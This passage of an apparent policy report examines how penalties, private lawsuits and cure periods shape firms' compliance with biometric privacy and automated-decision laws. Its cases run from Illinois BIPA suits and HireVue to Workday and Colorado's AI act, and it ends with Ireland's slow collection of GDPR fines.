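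Few of these suits concern automated decisions. A time clock confirms a worker's identity but doesn't evaluate the worker. Among the 121 consumer cases Harger examined closely, 42% involved security and identity checks and 19% involved tools for trying on products such as makeup virtually. The few cases that came closest to automated decisions involved software that processes insurance claims or supervises exams. Fensom and colleagues counted one federal suit over exam software in 2020 and eight in 2021, after universities had moved their exams online.

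## What companies changed in response to Illinois's biometric law

Lawyers filed more than 2,100 class actions under BIPA between 2019 and 2024, but that number doesn't measure how companies handled biometric data afterwards. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that scans people has their written releases, while a company that stops scanning is much easier to notice. The best-known responses are therefore decisions to stop scanning, although getting written releases may well be more common.

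### Consent forms and retention policies

White Castle began asking its workers for consent in 2018, and at least one equipment vendor has made its customers do the same. Samsara, which sells cameras for commercial vehicles, gave customers a sample policy and consent form, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. Samsara activated its Camera ID feature only after a customer certified twice that its drivers had signed consent forms. In November 2022 an Illinois trial judge dismissed the BIPA claims against Samsara, holding that these steps fulfilled its duty to give notice and get consent. The judge gave no written opinion, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Still, a vendor's rule can influence small employers that lawyers are unlikely to sue.

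An employer with signed forms can still face a class action. In the Universal Intermodal case, the judge certified the class even though some of its members might have signed, Law360 reported. The company can contest those workers' claims later but must keep paying lawyers in the meantime.

Outsiders can't count signed consent forms because employers keep them in personnel files. Retention policies are easier to count because BIPA requires companies to publish them. Researchers could search Illinois employers' websites for these policies, as students did in New York for bias audits, though a missing policy might only mean that the employer doesn't scan anyone. Companies sued over biometric time clocks would be a better sample because they probably used them.

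### Facebook's face recognition

In 2010, Facebook began using face recognition to suggest who appeared in people's photos. Illinois users sued under BIPA, and the company agreed to pay $650 million, less than 1% of its 2020 revenue. In November 2021, several months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook said it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, over a third of its users according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021).

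BIPA didn't require any of these changes outside Illinois, and even in Illinois Facebook could have kept the feature by getting written releases. The company's own explanation, in Pesenti (2021), *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, was growing public concern and a lack of clear rules from regulators. Popular Science lists other pressures, including bans on police use of the technology in some American cities. In 2019 Facebook had also paid a $5 billion federal fine, almost eight times the Illinois settlement, partly over misleading statements about face recognition.

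The settlement probably contributed to the shutdown, since it showed that face recognition could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in a single state. But we can't tell whether Facebook would have kept the feature without the settlement. The shutdown also made automatic photo descriptions less useful to blind users, because the descriptions no longer included people's names.

The company, by then called Meta, kept the DeepFace software behind the system and later returned to face recognition for narrower purposes. In October 2024 it announced that it would use the technology to combat scammers and help people regain access to their accounts, as Morris (2024) reported in *Meta is reviving facial recognition for Facebook and Instagram*. The company also uses it to detect advertisements that misuse public figures' faces, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to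 protect you from scams*.

### Features that companies withhold in Illinois

Google's Nest cameras can recognize a face, ask the owner whether it is familiar and adjust later alerts, but Google doesn't offer this service in Illinois, according to the radio station WJBC. Anja Lambrecht, a marketing professor at London Business School, describes the restriction as a precaution in *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, an interview published by Analysis Group, a consultancy that advises on litigation. She adds that Meta removed some avatars and filters from Facebook and Instagram in Illinois.

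An employer can ask each new worker to sign a consent form before using a biometric time clock, but Google can't easily get a written release from every courier its doorbell camera scans. For a product that scans strangers, requiring consent is close to a ban. Lower damages would make companies more willing to break the rule without making it any easier to follow. Legislators who wanted both privacy and familiar-face alerts would have to change the consent requirement, for example by allowing scans without consent if the camera stores the data only in the owner's home.

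### Payments without a visible change

It is often unclear what a company did after settling. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million over Google Photos, which grouped pictures of similar faces, and claimants received around $95 each (NPR Illinois, *Illinois Google users to receive about $95*, 2023). In February 2026 a judge approved another settlement, for $6 million, over two YouTube video-editing features (Mealey's, *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action*, 2026). Neither payment shows whether Google began asking for releases, stopped scanning Illinois users' faces or changed nothing.

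A company that has paid for its past scans now complies if it gets releases before scanning again. If it keeps scanning without them, it is treating settlements as a running cost. That makes little sense for an employer that uses biometric time clocks. If it hires 400 workers a year and would pay $900 for each if sued, skipping the releases would add $360,000 a year to what it could owe, while getting 400 signatures would cost very little. Skipping releases makes more sense for a company with millions of users, because some of them would refuse to sign.

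A settlement's end date also may not show when a company changed its practices, because that date often depends on when the court approved the settlement. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, has a settlement that covers interviews up to June 2026, more than three years after the company says it retired the software in dispute. Another settlement covers Illinois drivers who used Lytx dashboard cameras, which use AI to predict distracted driving, up to January 2025 (Willkie, 2025). That date does not establish that Lytx collected biometric data until then, and the company denies ever doing so unlawfully.

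### HireVue and automated hiring

BIPA has come closest to regulating an automated decision system in the case of HireVue's interviews. Applicants record answers to set questions, and employers can buy an add-on that scores them. According to Shaak's *Video Screening Co. HireVue Illegally Collected Illinois Job Applicants’ Facial Scans*, a class action accused HireVue of using an algorithm to analyze the shape of applicants' faces without their informed consent. The plaintiffs said the software used thousands of data points per interview to assess qualities such as personality and emotional intelligence.

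The order of events matters for deciding what BIPA changed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | The Illinois Supreme Court lets people sue under BIPA without showing harm |
| 2019 | The campaign group EPIC complains about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission |
| January 2020 | A separate Illinois law on AI video interviews takes effect |
| March 2020 | HireVue stops using facial analysis in new assessments |
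| January 2022 | Applicants sue HireVue under BIPA |
| February 2023 | HireVue retires the last of the older models |
| June 2026 | A court gives preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement |

HireVue decided to stop using facial analysis almost two years before the lawsuit, so the suit can't have caused the change. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, explained in *Industry leadership* that software had become much better at analyzing language and that facial data added little to HireVue's predictions of job performance. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people." EPIC (2021) noted that the change followed its complaint, in which it called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

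The general threat of BIPA suits may still have influenced HireVue, since lawyers were already filing over 300 class actions a year. A company that expected a lawsuit would have good reason not to mention BIPA when it announced the change. But if facial analysis added almost nothing to the scores, even a small expected penalty or a little bad publicity would have justified dropping it. HireVue's decision is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would give up a profitable feature that worked.

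The lawsuit had more opportunity to affect the older models, because HireVue's announcement (HireVue, 2021) covered only new assessments. Employers could keep using some older ones until February 2023, about a year after the suit began. HireVue had started phasing these models out in 2020, so it might have retired the last of them by then even without the lawsuit.

HireVue also improved its notices. Parker (2020), in *New Standards in Support of Transparency*, announced screens telling applicants whether AI would evaluate their answers and how the employer would use the result. He linked the change to the Illinois law on AI video interviews, which requires consent but sets no penalties. He did not mention BIPA. Companies may obey a law that has no penalties when compliance requires only an extra screen, especially if their customers worry about the law too.

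### The settlement with job applicants

HireVue argued in court that the video interview law replaced BIPA for its products. Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected this in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), reasoning that a company could owe duties under both laws. He also held that HireVue, which is based in Utah, could be sued in Illinois because it had knowingly sold its software to at least one company there. Out-of-state vendors, as well as their customers, may therefore face claims.

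The plaintiffs dropped the federal case in January 2026, two months after Daniel refused for the second time to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). HireVue then settled in an Illinois state court. Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026) reports a $3.75 million fund, to be divided equally among valid claimants after costs, with an estimated payment of $150 each. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund ($1.25 million), and each of the three representative plaintiffs for up to $6,000. If the court awards those amounts in full, the remainder would cover at most about 16,500 claims at $150 each. The court scheduled a hearing on final approval for October 28, 2026. HireVue denies that it collected data covered by BIPA or broke the law.

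The case also showed how hard it is for applicants to identify a violation. A former HireVue executive told the court that most customers didn't use the scoring add-on, and that only one of the six original plaintiffs had an interview that used it. Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022) reported HireVue's claim that nine of the ten interviews in the complaint had collected no visual data. If these claims are right, most of the plaintiffs had sued over software that never assessed them. Unlike a worker using a fingerprint scanner, an applicant who records a video can't see whether software analyzes it. A private right of action is therefore likely to work less well for decision tools unless applicants also receive reliable notice.

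HireVue still uses software to score applicants, but the company says in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) that the software transcribes each answer, scores the text and ignores facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. Pauses and tone still played a small part in early 2021, so the company has since dropped those too. In June 2026 it launched a voice-based AI interviewer (Hirevue, 2026). Its customer count grew from about 700 in 2021 to over 1,100 in 2025, which suggests that giving up facial analysis did the business little harm.

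BIPA does not help an applicant whom the software rates unfairly if the software uses only a transcript. HireVue also says that employers make the final decisions, so candidates must take any challenge to the employer. SCHUFA made a similar argument about the banks that used its scores. Removing facial analysis, which may well have been the worst part of the product, was a real improvement, but it left most questions about bias and explanation open.

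### Texas and its attorney general

Like Illinois, Texas requires companies to tell people about biometric collection and get their consent, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Texas didn't use its law for years, then sued Meta over Facebook's face recognition in February 2022 and Google later that year. Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois biometric data law a threat to businesses* lists Texas, Washington and Colorado as the other states with such laws, and none of the three allows private suits under them.

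| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | The attorney general |
| Maximum per violation | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or intentional | $25,000 |
| Meta's settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Meta's settlement per resident | About $50 | About $45 |
| Google's settlement | $100 million | About $1.4 billion, including other privacy claims |

Meta paid roughly the same amount per resident in Illinois and Texas. So public enforcement can produce very large payments without thousands of suits, at least from very large companies. Google's settlements in the two states are harder to compare because the Texas one also covered location tracking and private browsing.

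The timing suggests that private lawsuits influenced Facebook more than state enforcement did. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015, almost seven years before Texas did. Facebook announced the end of its face recognition system before Texas sued, so its $1.4 billion settlement with Texas can't have caused the shutdown. The Texas case may also have been easier to bring because years of litigation in Illinois had shown that such claims could succeed.

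The theory predicts that ordinary employers would get consent less often in Texas than in Illinois, but the settlements don't show whether they did. An Illinois warehouse that used fingerprint clocks without releases faced a realistic chance of a lawsuit after 2019. A similar warehouse in Texas faced much less risk because the attorney general had brought no cases and later concentrated on Meta and Google.

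The 2019 Illinois ruling made suits much easier there without changing Texas law, so researchers could estimate its effect by asking employers in both states when they began getting consent for fingerprint clocks. If the share getting consent rose from 20% to 60% in Illinois and from 10% to 20% in Texas, the ruling would account for about 30 of the 40 percentage points gained in Illinois. This would probably understate the effect, because a national employer might adopt its Illinois form in every state. Withheld features could pose a similar problem. Lambrecht says that companies have disabled some features in both Illinois and Texas, and if they did so in Texas because of Illinois suits, Texas isn't a clean comparison.

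### Who benefits from the suits

The technology industry's main complaint is that lawyers benefit most. Chamber of Progress' *Trial lawyers win, consumers & local businesses lose, law threatens helpful tech* promotes Harger's comparison of $11.5 million per law firm with $506 per person, which is based on only eight consumer settlements. Four firms made more than $30 million each from consumer settlements alone. Workers usually receive more than consumers. People who used finger scanners at the manufacturer Thermoflex may each get about $900 from a $9 million settlement, according to *$9 million settlement ends Thermoflex BIPA class action lawsuit* (Aljets, 2026). The payments of $95 from Google and an estimated $150 from HireVue are far below the $506 average.

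Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, not on who receives the money, and few lawyers would sue without legal fees. The stronger objection is that lawyers may negotiate a settlement that suits them and leaves their clients with little. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out a settlement with the face-search company Clearview AI in July 2026, partly because of such concerns. Judges could reduce this problem by asking what the company will change, as well as how much it will pay, before approving a settlement.

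Industry groups also object that companies pay when nobody has suffered harm. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replies that biometric databases attract thieves and that people generally can't change their biometrics once somebody has captured them. Punishing conduct that creates a risk can make sense, as in the economists' example of the substandard chemical tank, but that argument justifies a penalty in proportion to the risk. BIPA allows the same $1,000 for a missing consent signature and a poorly secured database, though the missing signature probably creates much less risk if the time clock it covers is well protected.

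Defenders of private suits can argue that they enforce the law without public investigators and can change company practices beyond Illinois, as with Facebook's shutdown of its face recognition system. But courts must handle the cases, and companies may pass their legal costs on to customers. Some companies have also withdrawn features only in Illinois, so nationwide change isn't automatic. Companies seem more likely to do this when they can easily switch a feature off in one state and it remains valuable elsewhere.

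The 2024 amendment may have given companies less relief than they hoped. Lawyer John Ochoa said that most cases had already been settling per person and that the demands he saw had changed little, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation*. Companies that want smaller settlements would therefore need a lower sum per person or a requirement to show harm. Some labor unions support further reform because they hope it will bring more jobs. A Chamber of Progress official argued that companies see Illinois as a "legal minefield" and avoid launching useful technology there, but Biometric Update noted that nobody had named a specific product.

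Lambrecht argues that the law can harm the consumers it aims to protect when they lose features they value, such as the Nest alerts and Meta's filters. That is a reasonable concern, but she offers no estimate of the loss. She suggests that online reviews can show how much people value a product, so researchers could compare Illinois reviews of Nest cameras with those from other states. But those reviews come from the cameras' owners, and a fair estimate of the law's effect would also have to count what visitors gained by not having their faces scanned.

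## Who may enforce the rules, and chances to fix a violation first

Legislators who write rules on automated decisions choose who can bring a case, as Illinois and Texas did for biometrics. They also decide whether a firm gets a cure period, which is time to fix the problem after a warning before it owes anything. Either choice can matter more than the size of the fine.

### Waiting for the letter

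The invented firm described earlier would spend $60,000 a year to comply. It has a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 fine, because the regulator opens a case against 5% of violators each year and fines some of them. If the regulator must first send a letter, and a firm that complies within 60 days owes nothing, the firm's cheapest plan is to wait for the letter. At 5% a year, the letter takes 20 years on average to arrive, and by then the firm has saved about $1.2 million. It then starts spending $60,000 a year to comply.

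Raising the fine to $50 million doesn't change this plan, because the firm never pays the fine. Finding violators faster only means the letter arrives sooner. The firm's only cost is answering the letter, and if lawyers charge $20,000 for that, it adds $1,000 a year to the expected cost of violating.

Actual cure periods are less generous, since a firm can miss the deadline or commit a violation that nobody can undo. If c is the chance that a firm escapes the fine by fixing the problem, then

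expected penalty = p × (1 − c) × F

With c at 90%, the expected penalty falls from $10,000 to $1,000. The break-even probability rises from 12% to 120%, so no amount of enforcement would make complying cheaper. The fine would have to be ten times as large to restore the original incentive.

Once the firm has received its letter, the regulator knows about it, and under some laws the firm gets no second chance. If the firm sees a 50% chance of a fine for relapsing, its expected penalty is $250,000 and it will keep complying. A cure period therefore leaves warned firms with a reasonable incentive to comply and other firms with very little. Letters are usually private, so competitors don't learn from them. Among the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, formal warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

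### Suits under older laws

Several American laws that predate modern hiring software let applicants sue over automated decisions, and none of them lets a defendant avoid liability by fixing the problem after a warning.

| | Workday | Eightfold | SafeRent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Ranks and matches job applicants | Scores job applicants | Scores prospective tenants |
| Main law | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Fair Housing Act |
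| Money | Nothing so far | Nothing so far | About $2.3 million |
| Changes agreed | None | None | Limits on scoring tenants with housing vouchers |
| Late 2026 | Dispute over whether applicants can sue as a group | Pending | Settled in 2024, limits still in force |

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news site's account of the court filings.

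In June 2026 the judge also allowed the claims under California law to proceed, reasoning that Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*; Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). A vendor based in a state with strong discrimination law may therefore face claims under that law from applicants elsewhere, though this is one trial judge's ruling.

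On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday says those classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It argues that it is a vendor that made none of the decisions, that the three disputed features came from two different companies, and that each customer switches them on and configures them separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age group. The hearing on that group is set for March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

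That hearing could decide whether Workday faces a serious penalty. Under federal age discrimination law, applicants can recover only lost pay, doubled if the violation was willful, with no fixed sum per person. Suppose a typical applicant could claim $30,000 and has a 10% chance of winning. A lawyer taking 30% could expect $900 from the case and would decline it. With 15,000 claimants and shared evidence, the same work becomes worthwhile. Workday's argument about configuration has some merit, because applicants have no claim if the employer rejected them without using the features. But only Workday and its customers have the records that would identify those applicants.

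The claim in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, does not require proof of bias. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like the credit and background checks that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. If so, applicants were entitled to notice, a say in whether the employer could get the report, and a chance to dispute errors. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described the case in October as an unresolved test of that theory. Eightfold denies wrongdoing.

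As under BIPA, damages under the credit-reporting theory could be large even without proof of loss. A willful violation carries $100 to $1,000 per person, so a vendor that had scored a million applicants could owe at least $100 million. The violation is a missing form, which is much easier to prove than discrimination. A vendor could comply by supplying the forms without changing its model, so a win for the plaintiffs would make scoring more visible but not necessarily fairer.

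The SafeRent case is the only one of the three that ended with changes to the scoring. Mary Louis, a Black woman who was renting with a housing voucher, sued after SafeRent's software led a landlord to turn her down. She and the other Massachusetts plaintiffs said the score hurt Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored that vouchers pay much of the rent. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of $2.275 million, including about $1.1 million for legal fees and costs. SafeRent denied breaking the law.

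For five years SafeRent must leave its score out of reports on applicants who use vouchers, unless an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the model. This restriction probably matters more than the money, which is small for a national company. It goes further than a signed consent form because it removes the disputed score from the decision. Landlords can still check applicants' credit records, so some of the disadvantage may remain.

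Private suits may soon be the main way to bring claims like these. Disparate impact rules can make a neutral-looking practice unlawful if it disadvantages one group. In June 2026 a federal memo argued that enforcing these rules contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination (Mills). An agency that takes that view will bring few cases over biased software, but the memo can't repeal the law that lets applicants sue.

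### The newer state rules

States have since written rules specifically for automated decisions, and they differ sharply on both choices.

| Rules | In force from | Who can bring a case | Guaranteed chance to fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | Affected people and the state | None |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Affected people and the state | None |
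| Texas AI act | January 2026 | Attorney general | 60 days |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Privacy agency and attorney general | None |
| Colorado automated decisions act | January 2027 | Attorney general | 60 days until 2030, with exceptions |

Illinois law bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. A person must first file a complaint with the state's Department of Human Rights and can then go to court. Unlike BIPA, the law provides no fixed damages per person, so lawyers have much less reason to look for cases in which nobody can show a loss.

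California's civil rights rules apply the state's existing job discrimination law to automated tools. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, so a good test may help the employer and the lack of one may hurt it. In New York, by contrast, the main legal effect of a published audit is to give claimants evidence.

Texas restricts enforcement most. Its act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate illegally, and a worse outcome for one group isn't enough to prove intent. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the firm doesn't fix, and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. An employer with an untested résumé scorer will rarely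 have intended any bias, so its probability of facing enforcement under the act is close to zero even without the cure period.

### Colorado's law as it now stands

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but that version never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, and on May 14, 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The replacement drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

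The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a firm to tell people that it uses software in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and several other areas. After an unfavorable decision, the firm has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable." Both vendors and users of the software must keep records for three years.

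Each violation can cost up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Colorado's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer separately, so an employer that failed to explain 1,900 rejections could in theory owe $38 million. If complying cost $60,000 a year, it would break even at about a 0.16% annual chance of that fine, or one fine a year for every 630 such employers. Courts are unlikely to impose the full amount, but Colorado's maximum is large for this field.

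The cure period takes away most of that deterrent. Until 2030, the attorney general must send a notice and wait 60 days whenever the office thinks a cure is possible. The office can skip the notice if it can show that the violation was knowing or repeated. In principle, this exception covers a firm that deliberately waits for a notice before complying, since that firm violates knowingly. But the office would have to prove that the firm knew, and a firm that never asks whether the law covers its tool leaves little evidence. The exception may therefore encourage firms not to check whether the law applies to them.

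The department may send few notices anyway. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra employee, or around 800 hours of work. If each notice took 20 hours to investigate and write, the new employee could send 40 a year, with no time for other work. Other consumer protection staff could help, but the department must also finish the rules and administer a separate new law on chatbots.

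EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that people can't take companies to court for violating their rights. They can't sue over the disclosure duties, but the law leaves existing discrimination claims intact. It confirms that both the vendor and the user of a tool can be liable, each in proportion to its fault, and voids contract terms that would shift a firm's own liability for discrimination to the other party. Firms also can't defend a discriminatory decision by blaming the software. Connecticut has barred the same defense since October 2026, in what Mills calls the strictest such provision in the country.

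Colorado's disclosures could help private plaintiffs. A rejected applicant who learns that a tool influenced the decision, and can find out its name and developer, has much of the information that the Workday plaintiffs are still fighting over. This gives an employer with a biased tool a reason to withhold the notices beyond saving their cost. Because of the cure period, the employer probably faces no penalty for withholding them until the attorney general writes.

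The law also requires the department to publish yearly figures, starting in January 2028, on actions filed, cure periods offered and cure periods that firms missed. These would be the best data on cure periods that any of the states requires. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, and both expire on January 1, 2030. The department will therefore have to publish figures only twice, and it won't have to publish any that show what happened after firms lost the right to a warning.

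### Federal attempts to override state laws

A firm also has to guess whether a state law will survive. If it sees a 50% chance that the federal government or a court will block the law before anyone enforces it, the expected penalty halves. Waiting has already benefited firms in Colorado, where a company that spent 2025 building the risk program required by the 2024 act was preparing for a duty that never applied.

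Part of the pressure came from a lawsuit that xAI, the AI developer owned by SpaceX, filed in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 law as unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the Justice Department joined the suit, in the Trump administration's first court action against state AI regulation. All sides, including Colorado's attorney general, then asked the judge to pause enforcement while legislators reconsidered the law. The judge agreed and gave xAI 28 days from any new rules or replacement law to renew its challenge, according to HR Dive (2026).

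Congress has produced several drafts that would override state AI laws. Republicans made one attempt in November 2025 (Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would override state laws for three years (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July the administration made its own proposal, which singled out Colorado's 2024 act even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

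The wording of any federal override would decide which state penalties survive. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the June draft as overriding state laws on AI development. Rules on how employers use finished products might fall outside that description, and ordinary discrimination law probably would too. An employer that stops complying because it expects an override could still be sued in a case like Mobley's.

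### California's experience with a cure period

California's general privacy law has the best-documented cure period. From July 2020, the attorney general could enforce the law only after giving a company 30 days to fix the violation. A year later, the office reported that 75% of the companies it had notified had complied within the 30 days, and the rest were still within that period or under investigation. Similarly, websites in France fixed the cookie banner problems behind all 94 of the regulator's orders.

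The figure covers only companies that got a letter, so it can't show how many others were waiting for one before complying. Other firms also had little to fear. In the two and a half years of the cure period, the state's only public penalty was a $1.2 million settlement in August 2022 with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had missed its deadline to fix violations.

The right to a warning ended in January 2023. Between February 2024 and February 2026, the state announced at least nine settlements and fines, ranging from about $345,000 to $2.75 million. The probability of enforcement rose from a very low base, partly because the cure period had ended and partly because a new privacy agency had started bringing cases alongside the attorney general. The first of the nine, a $375,000 settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned conduct from 2020, when the cure period still applied.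 Nobody has measured whether companies that never heard from the state behaved differently after 2023, which would show how much the cure period had weakened deterrence.

The DoorDash case also raised the question of what counts as a cure. The company had passed customers' data to a marketing cooperative without proper notice. The state argued that stopping wasn't enough, because a cure had to put customers back where they would have been had the company never sold their data, and DoorDash couldn't trace everyone who had received it. A similar standard would be hard to meet in hiring, because an employer can send 1,900 overdue explanations but can't reopen a job it filled months ago.

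### The case for a chance to fix

Colorado's timetable is the strongest argument for some leniency. The attorney general published draft rules on August 11, 2026 and took comments until October 26 (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The final rules are due by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others said this left too little time. Their complaint is reasonable, since a firm can't build a notice before it knows what the notice must contain.

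The attorney general has said the office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that this promise isn't binding and leaves its key words undefined. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, a grace period, or staged deadlines. Failing that, it asks that the rules include the promise and a cure procedure under which only systemic or uncorrected violations count as "knowing" or "repeated."

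Deterrence theory favors the Chamber's first request, a twelve-month delay, over its last, a cure period. A delay ends on a fixed date, so every firm has to be ready by then whether or not the regulator has noticed it. With a cure period, a firm can wait to comply until it receives a letter from the regulator, and most firms never receive one. The narrow reading of "knowing" and "repeated" would weaken deterrence further by sparing even deliberate violators a penalty for their first offense.

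Small firms are another reason for leniency. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law applies to organizations of every size, including nonprofits, and a ten-person company without a lawyer may break it unknowingly. California's privacy rules exempt businesses that have less than about $28 million in revenue and don't deal in personal data on a large scale. An exemption leaves small firms' applicants with no protection under the rules, whereas a cure period limited to small firms would at least get the violation fixed once somebody complained.

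Speed is the most practical advantage of letting firms fix violations first. A firm that gets a letter has 60 days to make the fix, while Mobley's case will be four years old when the judge decides whether his group can stay together. For a missing notice or a broken request form, a quick repair is probably worth more to future applicants than a fine years later, but it gives nothing to the people the firm has already turned away.

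Legislators could keep much of this benefit while weakening deterrence less. They could limit the chance to fix problems first to paperwork violations, let the regulator decide case by case, as California has done since 2023, or publish the names of firms that used it. They could also make the firm pay what it saved by not complying. In the example at the start, a firm whose letter came after ten years would owe $600,000 even if it fixed the problem at once, so waiting would no longer save it anything.

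## Penalties that are delayed, insured or never paid

A firm that receives a fine can appeal, and in Ireland it keeps the money until the courts decide. The expected penalty therefore has to account for appeals and delay:

expected penalty = p × s × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

where p is the enforcement probability, F is the announced fine, s is the chance that the fine survives appeal, t is the number of years before the firm pays, and r is the yearly return it can earn on the money in the meantime.

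Suppose an authority fines a company €100 million, and the company pays after five years. If it earns 8% a year, it can cover the fine by setting aside €68 million on the day of the announcement. A company that earns 3% would need to set aside €86 million, so delay is worth much more to firms that earn higher returns. If there is also an even chance that a court annuls the fine, the expected cost to the first company falls to €34 million in present value.

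Even a company certain to lose would gain €32 million from the delay, less its lawyers' fees. On a €125,000 fine, the same delay is worth about €40,000, which wouldn't pay for a long case. We should therefore expect firms to appeal large fines and pay small ones.

Delay doesn't always change the decision to comply. The multinational in the earlier example faced a €60 million fine for skipping human review that costs €60,000 a year. If appeals and delay cut the fine's value to 34% of the original amount, the probability of a fine at which compliance breaks even rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. That is still well below the 1.3% of GDPR cases that end in a fine. The company would also face legal bills and bad publicity long before it paid.

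### What Ireland has collected

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public list that the Irish regulator last updated in April 2026, covers 35 fines worth €4.04 billion. The regulator had collected 21 of them, worth €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. Most of the payers were public bodies and smaller organizations, such as universities, councils and a credit union, but one €17 million fine against Meta made up 85% of the money collected.

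Under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, even if nobody appeals. The regulator then sends a notice giving the organization 28 days to pay. If the organization appeals, the regulator can't collect anything until the case ends. Twelve fines were under appeal, and they accounted for nearly all the unpaid money. Two small ones still needed a court's confirmation. The low total collected therefore reflects the procedure more than outright refusals to pay.

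By September 2026, fines imposed by the Irish regulator totalled about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Business Recorder reports that large technology companies challenged all but two of the regulator's completed investigations in court.

Ireland imposed over half of the €7.1 billion in fines that DLA Piper counted across Europe. Other countries may collect a larger share of their fines than Ireland does, but even if they had collected everything except Amazon's annulled fine, Europe would have received only about a third of the total.

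### Large appeals in late 2026

The table shows the status of six large cases. When the Data Protection Commission updated its list in April 2026, five other fines of €251 million to €405 million were also under appeal, four against Meta and one against TikTok.

| Company | Fine | Year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (transfers to the US) | €1.2 billion | 2023 | Appeal can proceed after a February ruling |
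| Amazon | €746 million | 2021 | Annulled in March, new decision in preparation |
| TikTok (transfers to China) | €530 million | 2025 | Irish High Court upheld the fine in June |
| Google (location data) | €403 million | 2026 | Google has gone to court |
| LinkedIn | €310 million | 2024 | Irish Supreme Court to hear preliminary issues |
| WhatsApp | €225 million | 2021 | EU General Court has yet to rule on the merits |

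Google's challenge to its €403m fine is the newest (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, November 2026). LinkedIn's challenge is still at an early stage two years after its fine (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026).

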